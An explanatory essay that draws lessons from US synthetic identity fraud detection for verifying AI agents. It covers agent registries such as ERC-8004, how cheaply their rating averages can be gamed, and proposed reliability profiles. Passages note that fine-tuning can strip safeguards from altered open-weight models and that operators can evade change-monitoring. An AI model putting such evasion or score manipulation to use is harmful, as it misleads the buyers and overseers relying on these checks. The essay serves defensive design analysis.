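# What synthetic identity fraud detection teaches about verifying AI agents

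## Fabricated people, AI agents and the three things to verify

In synthetic identity fraud, someone invents a person, usually from a mix of real and made-up data, and borrows money in that person's name. It is more common in the United States than elsewhere because American lenders rely heavily on fixed personal details, especially the Social Security number, to tell applicants apart. To spot applicants who do not exist, lenders check credit bureau files, ask the government whether a Social Security number matches a name, look for details that several applicants share, and count how often a detail turns up. They also limit how much a new borrower can owe.

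AI agents raise a related problem. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as buying or selling with little or no supervision. Anyone can start, copy or abandon one for almost nothing, and a shop or bank has to decide what it needs to know about an agent before dealing with it. Lenders' methods are an obvious place to look for help, since lenders have spent years trying to work out whether a real person is behind an application. But some of those methods depend on facts about people that do not hold for software, so each must be examined separately.

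### Synthetic identities

For years the industry had no agreed definition of synthetic identity fraud. In autumn 2020 the Federal Reserve convened 12 fraud experts to write one, and they finished early in 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as combining pieces of identifying data to "fabricate a person or entity" for a dishonest purpose, motivated by money or another personal benefit. The experts sorted these pieces, called identity elements, into two kinds. Primary elements, such as a name, a date of birth or a Social Security number, usually identify one person when combined. Supplemental elements, such as a postal address, a phone number or an email address, make an identity more believable but cannot establish one.

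This definition depends on how the identity was created, not on payment behaviour, so it includes someone who makes up an identity to rent a flat and then pays the rent every month. The experts called that "fraud for living" and listed it beside credit repair (hiding a bad borrowing record), schemes in which the person never intends to repay, and other crimes such as money laundering. A lender that looks only for missed payments will therefore overlook some synthetic identities.

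Fraudsters create synthetic identities in three ways, according to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019). Fabrication uses no real data, manipulation slightly alters a real person's details, and compilation mixes real elements with false ones. The white paper's example is "Sam", a 30-year-old copywriter, married with two children, whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old and came from a data breach. The fraudster made up Sam's name, date of birth and identity documents, gave a P.O. box as the address, and filled Sam's social media accounts with pictures of real people or photographs from an image library. Sam is a compilation, and the child's Social Security number is Sam's only government-issued identifier.

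In ordinary identity theft, the thief borrows as an existing adult, who usually sees the charges and complains fairly soon. Nobody complains about Sam, because the number belongs to a five-year-old who has no reason to read a credit report. The misuse can go unnoticed until the child turns 18 and applies for a first car loan or student loan. Fraudsters favour the numbers of children, the elderly and the homeless for this reason. The lender bears most of the loss but may never learn that there was a fraud, because Sam's default looks much like that of a real borrower who ran out of money.

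Detection tools designed for identity theft did badly against synthetic identities. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection vendor, estimated in 2019 that traditional fraud models had failed to flag 85 to 95 percent of the applicants it identified as synthetic. The estimate is now dated, and because ID Analytics itself decided which applicants counted as synthetic, some of those the older models failed to flag may not have been synthetic.

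The white paper describes synthetic identity fraud in five steps. Fraudsters first put together an identity from stolen or invented data. They then apply for credit with it, and although the lender usually refuses, the application alone leads a credit bureau to open a file. They keep applying until a lender, sometimes a high-risk one, approves them. Over months or years, they build a good credit record by repaying on time and often by paying a stranger to add the identity to an account in good standing. Finally, they "bust out" by borrowing up to the limit and disappearing.

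### How much lenders lose

The newest estimate from the credit bureau TransUnion puts US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026, including $1.5 billion in car loans (Pogorelec, 2026, *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure*). Exposure means the credit to which suspected synthetic identities have access, so the figure is a potential loss. It was $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 and $2.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026), which covers car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans.

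Mitek, which sells identity checks, and the research firm Datos Insights estimated actual losses on US unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. CFO Dive reports that they project more than $3.1 billion for 2026. For years before that, the figure people quoted was $6 billion for 2016, from the consultancy Auriemma Group, which also put the average loss at more than $15,000 a case.

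The firms much more likely counted different things than recorded a real collapse and partial recovery between the figures of $6 billion in 2016, $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025. Auriemma's 2016 figure, for instance, leaves out losses that fell on auto lenders, while car loans are the largest part of TransUnion's total. Even with that omission, the 2016 figure is more than twice either of the newer ones.

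The recent estimates also conflict. Without car loans, TransUnion's exposure at the end of 2025 comes to about $1.0 billion, roughly a third of what Mitek and Datos estimate lenders lost on unsecured credit that year. Exposure measures credit on a single date, so if that credit turned over quickly, a year's losses could in principle exceed it. Still, a gap this large suggests that the two estimates count different borrowers as synthetic. In car lending, reported losses are instead much smaller than exposure. CDG News reported that losses from synthetic fraud had grown from $93 million to $208 million, and even the higher figure is less than a fifth of TransUnion's auto exposure at any year-end since 2021.

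It is not even clear whether synthetic identity fraud is rising or falling. TransUnion's exposure figure fell in 2025, but Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) describes a LexisNexis Risk Solutions study of more than 100 billion online transactions that found an eight-fold rise worldwide, to 11 percent of all frauds. These findings could both be right, since TransUnion's figure is a dollar amount for four kinds of US loan and LexisNexis's is a share of fraud cases worldwide. TransUnion also suspects that fraudsters are moving to industries with weaker defences. The size of the US exposure is uncertain too, because TransUnion lowered its figure for 2024 from more than $3.3 billion, as reported in FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*, to $3.1 billion.

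Part of the trouble is that lenders often do not investigate why an account defaulted, because investigating costs money and won't recover the debt. Lenders also define synthetic identity fraud differently. The 2021 definition was meant to standardize this, but adoption is voluntary. Most of the estimates also come from firms with something to sell. TransUnion calculates exposure with a "proprietary formula". The Mitek and Datos study draws on interviews and a survey of 114 fraud executives, according to RegTech Analyst's *Why synthetic fraud is now a systemic risk for banks*. Staff of TransUnion, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and SentiLink, another detection company, sat on the group that wrote the definition, according to the member list in the Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021). A commercial interest does not make a number wrong, and TransUnion did publish a falling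 one, but outsiders cannot check the calculations.

The estimates support "billions of dollars" but little more. Without a trustworthy count of synthetic identities, nobody can say how much any one method has reduced them, so the case for borrowing a lender's method has to rest mostly on how it works.

### One purchase by an agent

Suppose the owner of a café asks a shopping service to find a coffee grinder for under $250 and buy it. The service's software, called the agent, searches several shops, compares the grinders, chooses one, enters the delivery address and pays. The agent contains a model, the trained AI system that interprets the request and picks each next action, which a different company may well have developed. The shopping service has added a configuration, which consists of standing instructions, access to a browser and a payment card, and a spending limit. When the café owner's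 request arrives, the service starts one running copy of the agent, called an instance, and it may start thousands more that afternoon for other customers.

The shopping service is the operator because it runs the agent, and the café owner is the principal because the agent acts on her behalf. If she ran the agent on her own computer, she would be both. The shop that sells the grinder receives an order with a name, an address and a card number. From these it may be unable to tell which model placed the order, who ran it, or whether a person asked for the grinder.

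Purchases by AI agents are still rare. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times figures from the payment processor Stripe, which recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts their share at about one in 6,150 orders. Much larger figures, such as Salesforce's forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" Cyber Week sales, count far more than the orders agents place themselves.

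Growth from this small base is very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders on Forter's network in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. It counts only orders that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Lichtenberg's *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Accenture Song, a marketing and design business, thinks agents could make 10 percent of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases next year. This is a guess, and the executive's clients would welcome it. But if agents make even half that share of purchases, shops have about a year to decide what to check.

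### Provenance, accountability and uniqueness

Birch (2026) argues in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that a merchant who receives an order now has to ask which agent placed it, whom the agent is acting for, and whether that party told it to place the order. The first question concerns provenance, and the other two concern accountability. Answering them is probably enough for a shop selling a single coffee grinder. But a shop that allows two grinders per customer, or anyone who collects votes, reviews or competing bids, also needs to know whether several agents are acting for separate parties.

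The three aims have the following meanings:

- **Provenance** is where an agent comes from: who released it, and which model and configuration it runs.
- **Accountability** is the possibility of tracing an agent's action to someone whom a contract or a court can oblige to answer for it.
- **Uniqueness** is assurance that identities presented as separate are separate in the sense that matters for the purpose.

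Lenders seldom had to check these three things separately. A human being has one body, so a lender that finds the person behind an application knows whom to sue and can count that person once. With Sam, the lender can do neither, because there is no Sam to sue and the person behind Sam may be running fifty other identities. Provenance hardly comes up in lending, because human applicants don't have different versions. With AI agents, any one of the three checks can fail while the other two succeed.

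Provenance matters because an agent's behaviour depends on the model it runs. Suppose a wholesaler lets a customer's purchasing agent see its confidential price list because the customer has promised that the agent runs a well-tested model that is hard to trick into revealing secrets. The customer is a solvent company with a signed contract, and it uses a single agent. But to save money, it has quietly replaced the model with one that it downloaded and altered. The wholesaler knows whom to sue and how many agents it is dealing with, but it is wrong about how the agent will behave. This swap is easy with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can modify these models without any control by the original developer, and that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo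 some of the techniques developers use to remove harmful knowledge. Even if the customer truthfully names the model it started from, the wholesaler may therefore learn little about the agent it is dealing with.

Accountability alone fails when an agent runs exactly the software its credential describes, and is the only one of its kind, but acts for a shell company with no assets and no director anyone can find. The agent orders goods on credit and the company never pays. Agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, as Birch observes, so each one needs a legal entity behind it. If the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Of the three failures, this one most resembles Sam's case.

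Uniqueness matters if, for example, a hospital invites bids for a cleaning contract and receives three, each from an agent. All three agents run the models they claim to run, and each can bind a registered, solvent company that would honour the contract. But one holding company owns all three companies and has set their prices, so the hospital does not have three competing bids. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many to gain influence or escape a limit. The correct number of agents depends on why the hospital is counting. If it only wanted to know which company was liable for a broken window, the three would count as separate.

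### Whether a lending method transfers

Every lending method relies on some pattern that holds for people. Judging whether the method will work on agents means identifying that pattern, checking whether agents have a counterpart to it, and estimating how much the counterpart costs to fake.

Lenders partly lost one check when the regularity it relied on ended. Until June 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number indicated a place, so a lender could compare them with where the applicant claimed to come from. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random, partly to protect their integrity, and the comparison stopped working for new numbers without fraudsters having to outwit it. ID Analytics later estimated that nearly 40 percent of synthetic identities used a randomised number.

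Agents have no natural counterpart to a birthplace. An agent's identifier can reveal its place or date of issue only if the issuer built that in, and an operator who dislikes what it reveals may be able to ask for another. For a method like this one to work on agents, someone would first have to create the pattern and then protect it.

Where a counterpart does exist, its value depends on how much it costs to fake. According to an Experian list that the Federal Reserve reprinted, criminals in 2019 charged $1 for a Social Security number and $30 for a bundle with a name, the number and account details. At those prices, the data itself gave lenders very little protection. Months or years of on-time repayment cost the fraudster far more. The value of a check also depends on how much the fraudster stands to gain. One that costs $30 to defeat is good protection for a single $20 order but almost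 none for a $15,000 line of credit.

The cost of making a fake can fall. TransUnion contends that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now coordinate loan applications that once took a fraud ring ten people. TransUnion sells a remedy for this fraud and offers the comparison as an illustration, not a measurement, but cheaper labour would lower the cost of any fake that consists mainly of work. Copying lowers the cost further for agents. A fraudster who wants a second Sam has to build another credit history month by month, whereas an operator can duplicate an agent, and the duplicate will also pass any method that examines only part of the software itself. For agents, the important cost is therefore that of the hundredth fake, which may be close to nothing even if the first took a year to make.

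## Credit files and agent registries: when a record counts as evidence

Lenders use credit files to judge whether an applicant pays debts and, partly, whether the applicant exists. The credit bureau that keeps the file never meets the applicant. It relies on lenders to send an enquiry when someone applies for credit and then report how each borrower repays. Firms that send these reports are called furnishers. Public registries for AI agents also consist of information that others submit. Whether such a record is good evidence depends mainly on who can add to it and how difficult or risky it is for them to add a false entry.

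### How a rejected application creates a file

A credit bureau opens a file even when the lender refuses the application, because the bureau treats anyone it has no record of as a new consumer. When Sam, the invented copywriter, first applies for a credit card, the bureau reports no history and the lender refuses, but the next lender to ask will find a file. The Federal Reserve calls this file the identity's so-called "proof" of existence, although it proves only that someone once applied for credit.

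The bureau also presumes that the first applicant to use a Social Security number is its rightful holder. Anyone who applies later with the same number has to prove who they are, including the child to whom the government issued it. That child is five and may not apply for credit until 18, so Sam's creator may have 13 years to use the number before the child does.

The bureau does this because it has little other information. A Social Security number it has never seen conflicts with nothing in its records, and every real borrower also starts without a credit file. The consultancy McKinsey's *Fighting back against synthetic identity fraud* (2019) points out that a new synthetic file looks identical to the files of many real people who are new to credit. At that time, the Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers, was still building an electronic check that could have told them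 apart.

Researchers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, classify adults whose credit files contain only enquiries as having no credit record, because an enquiry does not show that anyone used credit (Kambara and Luce, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). In a sample from December 2010, this change in classification alone moved about 1 percent of adults, or more than two million people, into the "no record" group. A lender could sensibly follow the same rule and give no weight to a file until some lender has extended credit.

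### Borrowed history

Sam next needs a record of repayment. Paying a stranger to add Sam to a good account as an authorised user, known as piggybacking, is quicker than building that record. In many cases an authorised user acquires the account's established history, so Sam may gain years of punctual payments that someone else made before Sam existed. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 50 percent of synthetic identities use piggybacking. Instead of paying a stranger, fraudsters can also attach a new identity to an older synthetic one that already has good credit.

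Lenders cannot ignore credit history established through someone else, because many real people start with it. According to the CFPB's *Becoming Credit Visible* (2017), 9.6 percent of consumers got their first credit record by becoming an authorised user, and about 15 percent opened their first account with a co-borrower. The CFPB found that 30 percent of people in higher-income areas established credit through someone else, compared with 14.9 percent in lower-income areas.

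When a mother adds her son to her credit card, her good record is some evidence about him, because she knows him and will have to pay if he overspends. A stranger who sells a place on an account may never have met the buyer and may never hand over a card. The credit bureau receives much the same entry in both cases. A large number of users can suggest that places are being sold, since few families need dozens of people on one card.

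### Depth and consistency

A credit file that a fraudster started from nothing is new, and it may be too new for the age of the person it describes. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of a 40-year-old with a six-month credit file. Most 40-year-olds have had a file for many years, so a lender has reason to ask why this applicant has no earlier credit history.

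The order in which records appear also matters. A real person's first record tends to come from an event such as a birth or a driving licence application, while a synthetic identity's first record is more likely to come from a credit enquiry. LexisNexis found that the number of identities first reported by a credit bureau rose by 800 percent in 2015, although the total number of new identities in the United States stayed roughly constant. The Federal Reserve treats this as a possible sign of more fabrication, but LexisNexis did not establish how many of the new identities were false.

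McKinsey's 2019 article extends the same reasoning beyond credit bureaus. Real people leave traces in dozens of unconnected databases. These traces have depth if they contain a lot of data going back years, and they are consistent if the same address, email account and phone number appear in several databases. A real teacher, for example, might have a ten-year-old student loan, a few former employers and several previous addresses.

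To test this idea, McKinsey took 15,000 profiles from a consumer-marketing database and compared them with nine outside sources, including social media, phone, property and financial records. The sources supplied more than 22,000 distinct fields, from which McKinsey derived about 150 measures. Some covered depth, such as the age of a person's first loan and of their email address, and others covered consistency, such as whether a phone number led back to the same name. McKinsey combined the measures into one score for each profile, then used machine-learning models to adjust the scores of people with an innocent reason for a shallow record, such as a recent school leaver with a new email address.

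In the results, 85 percent of profiles had high depth and consistency, 10 percent fell just outside the normal range, and 5 percent looked suspicious. One suspicious profile, "John", had a phone number linked to two different names, an email address less than three months old, and no offline records going back a year. Too much consistency can also be a warning sign, because an entirely made-up identity may keep the same address and phone number for years, while real people move.

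The test showed that a bank could compute such scores, but not how well they catch fraud. McKinsey does not say how many of the 750 suspicious profiles were fake, or how many of the other 14,250 were. It probably could not have known, since it says banks had uncovered too few synthetic identities to train a model on. The better argument for the method is that depth is hard to fake. A fraudster cannot backdate a new email account, and has to plant matching traces with several record-keepers that have no reason to cooperate.

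### Real people with little history

Many real people have shallow records too. The Federal Reserve warns that a lender that looked only at the length of a credit history would penalise immigrants and people who have recently left poverty or prison. Fewer adults lack a credit record altogether than researchers used to think. For a decade, the standard estimate was that 26 million American adults, or 11 percent, had no credit record in December 2010. Kambara and Luce found that the data left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, and they cut the 2010 estimate to 13.5 million. Their estimate for December 2020, the latest date they cover, was 7.0 million, or 2.7 percent of adults. Another 9.8 percent had a record but no credit score.

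The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives matching figures of 7 million and 25 million, and labels the 25 million "thin file". That label is a little misleading here because, according to Kambara and Luce, more than half of the adults with an unscored record had a stale one, with no recent activity. A new synthetic identity would not have a long-dormant file. The adults who resemble Sam are the 2.7 percent with no record and the 3.9 percent whose record contains too little information to score, about 17 million people in total.

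Suppose that one in 100 of a lender's applicants is synthetic (a made-up rate), that all synthetic applicants have little or no credit history, and that the real applicants are typical of American adults. Out of 1,000 applicants, 10 would be synthetic and about 65 would be real people with equally little history. If the lender refused all 75, it would stop every synthetic applicant, but 87 percent of the applicants it turned away would be real. Some might be 40-year-olds with long histories, because bureaus sometimes fail to match part of a person's record to the main file, and the fragment can look like a new borrower's file.

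Using more sources helps some of these people, such as a former prisoner who has a birth record and an old driving licence. It probably helps recent immigrants least, since most of their history is in another country. McKinsey therefore proposes using a low score only to decide whom to check further. The bank would offer those applicants little or no credit until they had, for instance, shown documents in person or passed a face match. A shallow file is a good reason to ask for more evidence but a poor reason to refuse someone, so this seems right to the extent that honest newcomers can pass the further checks.

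### A public file for agents

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give AI agents something like a public credit file. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without any previous relationship. It runs on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls and anyone can add to for a small fee. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later.

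The standard defines three registries:

- **The Identity Registry** gives each agent a number and a token, which the owner can transfer to someone else. The token can hold a link to a registration file, stored elsewhere, in which the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can also leave the link blank.
- **The Reputation Registry** holds ratings. A rating is a number with up to two tags that indicate what the number measures. The rater can add a link to supporting evidence, such as proof of payment.
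- **The Validation Registry** is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. It was not yet running on these three blockchains in mid-May 2026.

Registering an agent is much like Sam's first application. The registry opens an entry without anyone checking that a working agent exists.

The 2025 draft was stricter about ratings than the version that went live. Under the draft, an agent would authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. Only accepted clients could have rated the agent, though it could have accepted only friendly ones. In the live version, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get round this rule by opening another account.

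Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings, with these results for each blockchain:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
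| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 agents, 7 percent of the total, had a valid file and a declared service, and a declared service may not work. On BSC, 79 percent of agents had a valid file that declared no service. Many of these files came from templates, and two templates account for 85 percent of the BSC agents with a usable description. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours. Of these, 2,144 had a link, and only 72 of the links led to a readable file.

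An empty entry may be honest, since owners may want to reserve one before an agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in batches for other people. But few of the empty entries are likely to become working agents, because owners who added a missing link usually did so within a day of registering and rarely came back after that.

In a test similar to McKinsey's, Xiong and colleagues scored agents on how complete their registration was and on whether the owner had been active since, for example by updating the file or replying to a rating. Only 0.9 percent had both a fairly complete registration and later activity. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so a complete registration did not indicate that anyone was still maintaining the agent. Ratings were also inconsistent across blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation between their average ratings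 on the two was 0.05, though this may be partly because raters on different blockchains measure different things.

Even a high score on such a test would be weaker evidence for an agent than for a person, because depth and consistency are hard to fake only when the records come from sources the subject does not control. John does not control his phone company or the vehicle registry, but on ERC-8004 the same owner can write an agent's registration file, update it every month and write the ratings from other accounts.

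### What it costs to move a score

A lender that reports a repayment to a credit bureau has normally made a loan. An ERC-8004 rating does not require a transaction, and almost none of the ratings in the study came with proof of payment or a link to a task. Raters do not have to attach such evidence, so its absence does not prove that they never used the agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer had ever sent money to anyone on Base by the type of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings.

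Some of the other reviewers may have used free agents or paid in another way, but a buyer cannot tell from the ratings which reviewers never dealt with the agent. Many reviewers also appear to be linked to one another. In Liu's smaller sample, one account wrote 65.8 percent of all ratings.

The ratings are also hard to compare because the standard lets each rater choose the scale. Some people score out of 5, some score out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, ratings with the tag "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so readers can't tell from an agent's average rating whether it is good or bad.

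Even if everyone used the same scale, the registry's own summary of an agent's ratings would be easy to manipulate, because it is a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. One more rating, *v*, makes the average (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). An attacker who wants the average to equal some target *τ* can solve for *v*:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

If an agent has four ratings that average 80, and a buyer deals only with agents whose average is at least 90, an attacker can get the agent to 90 by adding one rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130. The registry will accept it, since the only limit on a rating's size is 10³⁸. An attacker can also lower an average this way. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

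A registry could refuse any rating above 100. The attacker would then need several top ratings, and the number required, *k*, is

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*), rounded up.

For the agent with four ratings, *k* is 4 × 10/10 = 4, which costs about one cent on Base. If the agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 80, the attacker would need another 1,552, which would cost a little over $4. The cost rises only in proportion to the number of existing ratings, and few agents have many. The average number of ratings per rated agent was between 2.0 and 6.8, depending on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, where raters seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needs one top rating to pass a threshold of 90. The attack therefore costs between $0.0027 and $0.055.

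They recommend replacing the average with a median or a similar measure, so that one absurd number cannot decide the result. This would help, but an attacker who writes more than half of the ratings also controls the median. An attacker facing four honest ratings needs five false ones, which cost less than two cents on Base. No way of combining ratings will make the score reliable as long as they are this cheap and this few.

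So far the sums at stake are small too. Among the Base agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating but hardly worth a fraudster's time. But *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting agents' payments, points out that a buyer may put any amount of money at risk if it turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision.

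The ERC-8004 specification itself warns that Sybil attacks can distort an average of all ratings, and it makes anyone who requests a summary choose whose ratings to include. A buyer who knew which raters were honest could ignore the others, but the services meant to identify honest raters did not exist when Xiong and colleagues did their study.

### Would a credit bureau for agents work?

A credit bureau avoids much of this trouble by choosing whose reports to accept. The argument for a similar bureau for agents assumes that furnishers are identified, report real transactions, and are responsible for their errors. If all three hold, a good record should be hard to fake, and buyers should be able to rely on it.

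The bureau can easily identify its furnishers, because payment processors and online marketplaces are named companies under contract, and it can expel any that lie. An ERC-8004 rater who gets a bad reputation can open a new account. But named companies can be dishonest too. The Federal Reserve describes fraudsters who set up fictitious businesses, some of which extend credit to synthetic identities. The bureau would therefore also have to vet its furnishers, which would be much easier with a few large payment companies than with every shop on the internet.

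The premise about real transactions is harder to satisfy. If a lender truthfully reports two years of punctual payments, its own money was at risk for that time and somebody did pay. With agents, a fraudster who controls two accounts could use one to buy a $1 service from the other and have both confirm the sale, losing only the fees. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task, but proof of payment is weak evidence unless the payer and the payee are independent.

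Even a real sale may be weak evidence that an agent does its job. When the café owner's agent buys a coffee grinder, the shop can report that the payment went through and wasn't reversed, but it doesn't know whether this was the grinder she wanted. Its report is therefore good evidence only that someone pays the agent's bills. The café owner knows more about how well the agent did, but she has only one purchase to report and no contract with a bureau.

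American lending law imposes duties to deal with errors, but they work unevenly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives banks and credit bureaus limited time to review a dispute. According to the Federal Reserve, fraudsters exploit this by sending a bank more disputes than it can investigate before the deadline, which keeps bad information off a synthetic identity's credit report. Honest consumers have trouble too. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* cites a CFPB report in which complaints roughly double every year from 2023, with inaccurate data and identity problems among the recurring causes.

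ERC-8004 imposes no equivalent duty to correct a false rating, though the rater may withdraw it and anyone may post a reply. A bureau for agents could write such a duty into its contracts with furnishers. It would then have to pay people to settle disputes, and it would need a defence against operators who dispute every bad report.

The argument also tacitly assumes that the subject of the record stays the same. A woman who repaid a loan last year is the same woman this year, but an agent can keep its ERC-8004 number while its owner changes the model, rewrites its instructions or sells the token. Because the ratings belong to the number, the buyer of a token gets a history that someone else earned, as in piggybacking, but without having to share an account.

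An operator can easily escape a bad history, though, by abandoning the agent and registering another. Buyers would therefore have to be suspicious of every agent without a record, which would put honest new agents in the same position as immigrants without credit files. Agents might face this problem repeatedly if each new version had to start without a record.

One remedy is to keep the file on the operator. A company usually remains the same company when it changes its software, and a long record of paid invoices is worth protecting. All three original premises are also easier to meet, because suppliers and lenders already report on businesses. But a file on the operator contains little information about how the current version of its agent behaves.

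### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a record for that purpose in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons. The draft is about agents at banks and other financial firms. Each profile covers one deployment: a particular version of a model together with its surrounding software, tools, access rights, hosting and accountable owner. An agent with read-only access to a test system and the same agent with access to live accounts would need separate profiles.

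The profile claims only that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated kind of work, for stated types of action and under stated controls. In one of the draft's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it needs a person's approval to put those changes into effect and may not alter access controls at all. A tester could show that such a claim is false, which would be impossible for a rating of 92 with no scale or task attached.

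Profiles come in three levels, depending on the evidence:

- **Level 1:** the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent.
- **Level 2:** the institution tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3:** a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

The part of the claim with the weakest evidence sets the overall level. An agent must also meet minimum requirements that good results elsewhere cannot offset. An agent that drafts reports on suspected financial crime, for example, fails if it makes up a fact, however well it does on average. This avoids the main weakness of ERC-8004's scores, in which enough good ratings can outweigh any failure.

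Every profile has an end date and a list of changes that void it sooner, such as a new kind of work, actions with more serious consequences, the removal of an important safeguard, or a new model that could alter the behaviour the tests measured. The coding agent's profile lasts for one month at most. In another example, a vendor updates the model behind a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

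In a credit file, a long history is worth more than a short one, and a missed payment stays on record for seven years. That makes sense for people, who change slowly. But an agent's test results should expire, because its operator can replace the model overnight and last year's test may have been of different software.

But because profiles expire, they can never acquire depth, and an agent's owner needs only a recent test, not a long history. A profile's value therefore depends almost entirely on who ran that test. To an outsider, a Level 1 profile is little better as evidence than an ERC-8004 registration file, except that a named person has signed it. A Level 3 profile could be much better, but Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify as an assessor or what rules would prevent conflicts of interest. Frequent expiry also makes independent testing expensive. Hsu and colleagues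 leave open which changes should require a full retest and which only a partial one, and for an agent that changes every few weeks, the answer may determine whether anyone can afford Level 3.

Expiry also works only if someone notices the change. The wholesaler's customer that secretly replaced its model was unlikely to report itself. Hsu and colleagues want monitoring software to detect such changes, and an agent's credential to refer to its profile so that others can check which deployment they are dealing with. Both help when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator that controls the monitoring can interfere with it. The draft also mentions cancelling profiles automatically after a set number of days unless the owner renews them, but a dishonest owner would renew them.

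The proposal has not yet been tested in practice. Hsu and colleagues plan first to check whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. If the proposal works, it will be most useful to a firm that is about to give someone else's agent access to its accounts or confidential data. A supplier that only wants to know whether it will be paid for a delivery of coffee grinders would learn more from the operator's credit history.

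## Checking an identity with the body that issued it

A credit bureau knows about Sam only what lenders report, and the lenders took it from Sam's applications. But the Social Security Administration (SSA) issued Sam's number to a child and recorded the child's name and date of birth. In an issuer check, a lender asks the SSA whether a number, name and date of birth belong together, and the answer can expose Sam on the first application. A shop could check an agent the same way, but only if a trustworthy body had issued the agent's identity.

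### What a bank has to collect

The federal rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires US banks to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. For most Americans, the identification number is their Social Security number. For credit card accounts, the bank may get these details from a third party, as long as it has them before it extends credit.

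The bank also needs procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer. It can inspect a passport or driving licence, or compare the customer's details with another source. The rule does not require the bank to check with the SSA, and it allows a credit bureau as the source. A bank could therefore verify Sam's identity against a credit file that Sam's own applications created. The rule does require a street address, so Sam's P.O. box would not be enough.

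### What the digits used to reveal

Until 25 June 2011, a lender could learn something from a Social Security number alone. The first three digits indicated an area, the next two were a group number, and the last four ran from 0001 to 9999 within each group. The Social Security Administration issued the groups in this order: odd numbers from 01 to 09, even numbers from 10 to 98, even numbers from 02 to 08, then odd numbers from 11 to 99.

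The public High Group List showed the latest group the SSA had reached in each area. If an area had reached group 08, a number from there with 98 in the middle was plausible, but one with 11 was impossible because the SSA had not started on that group. The group also indicated roughly when the SSA had issued the number, which a lender could compare with the applicant's age.

Unfortunately, a pattern that helps a lender check a number also helps a criminal guess one. *Consequences of Social Security Number* cites work by Acquisti and Gross from 2009 on finding the narrow range in which a person's number was likely to fall. Random assignment makes it harder to reconstruct a number from public information, according to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*

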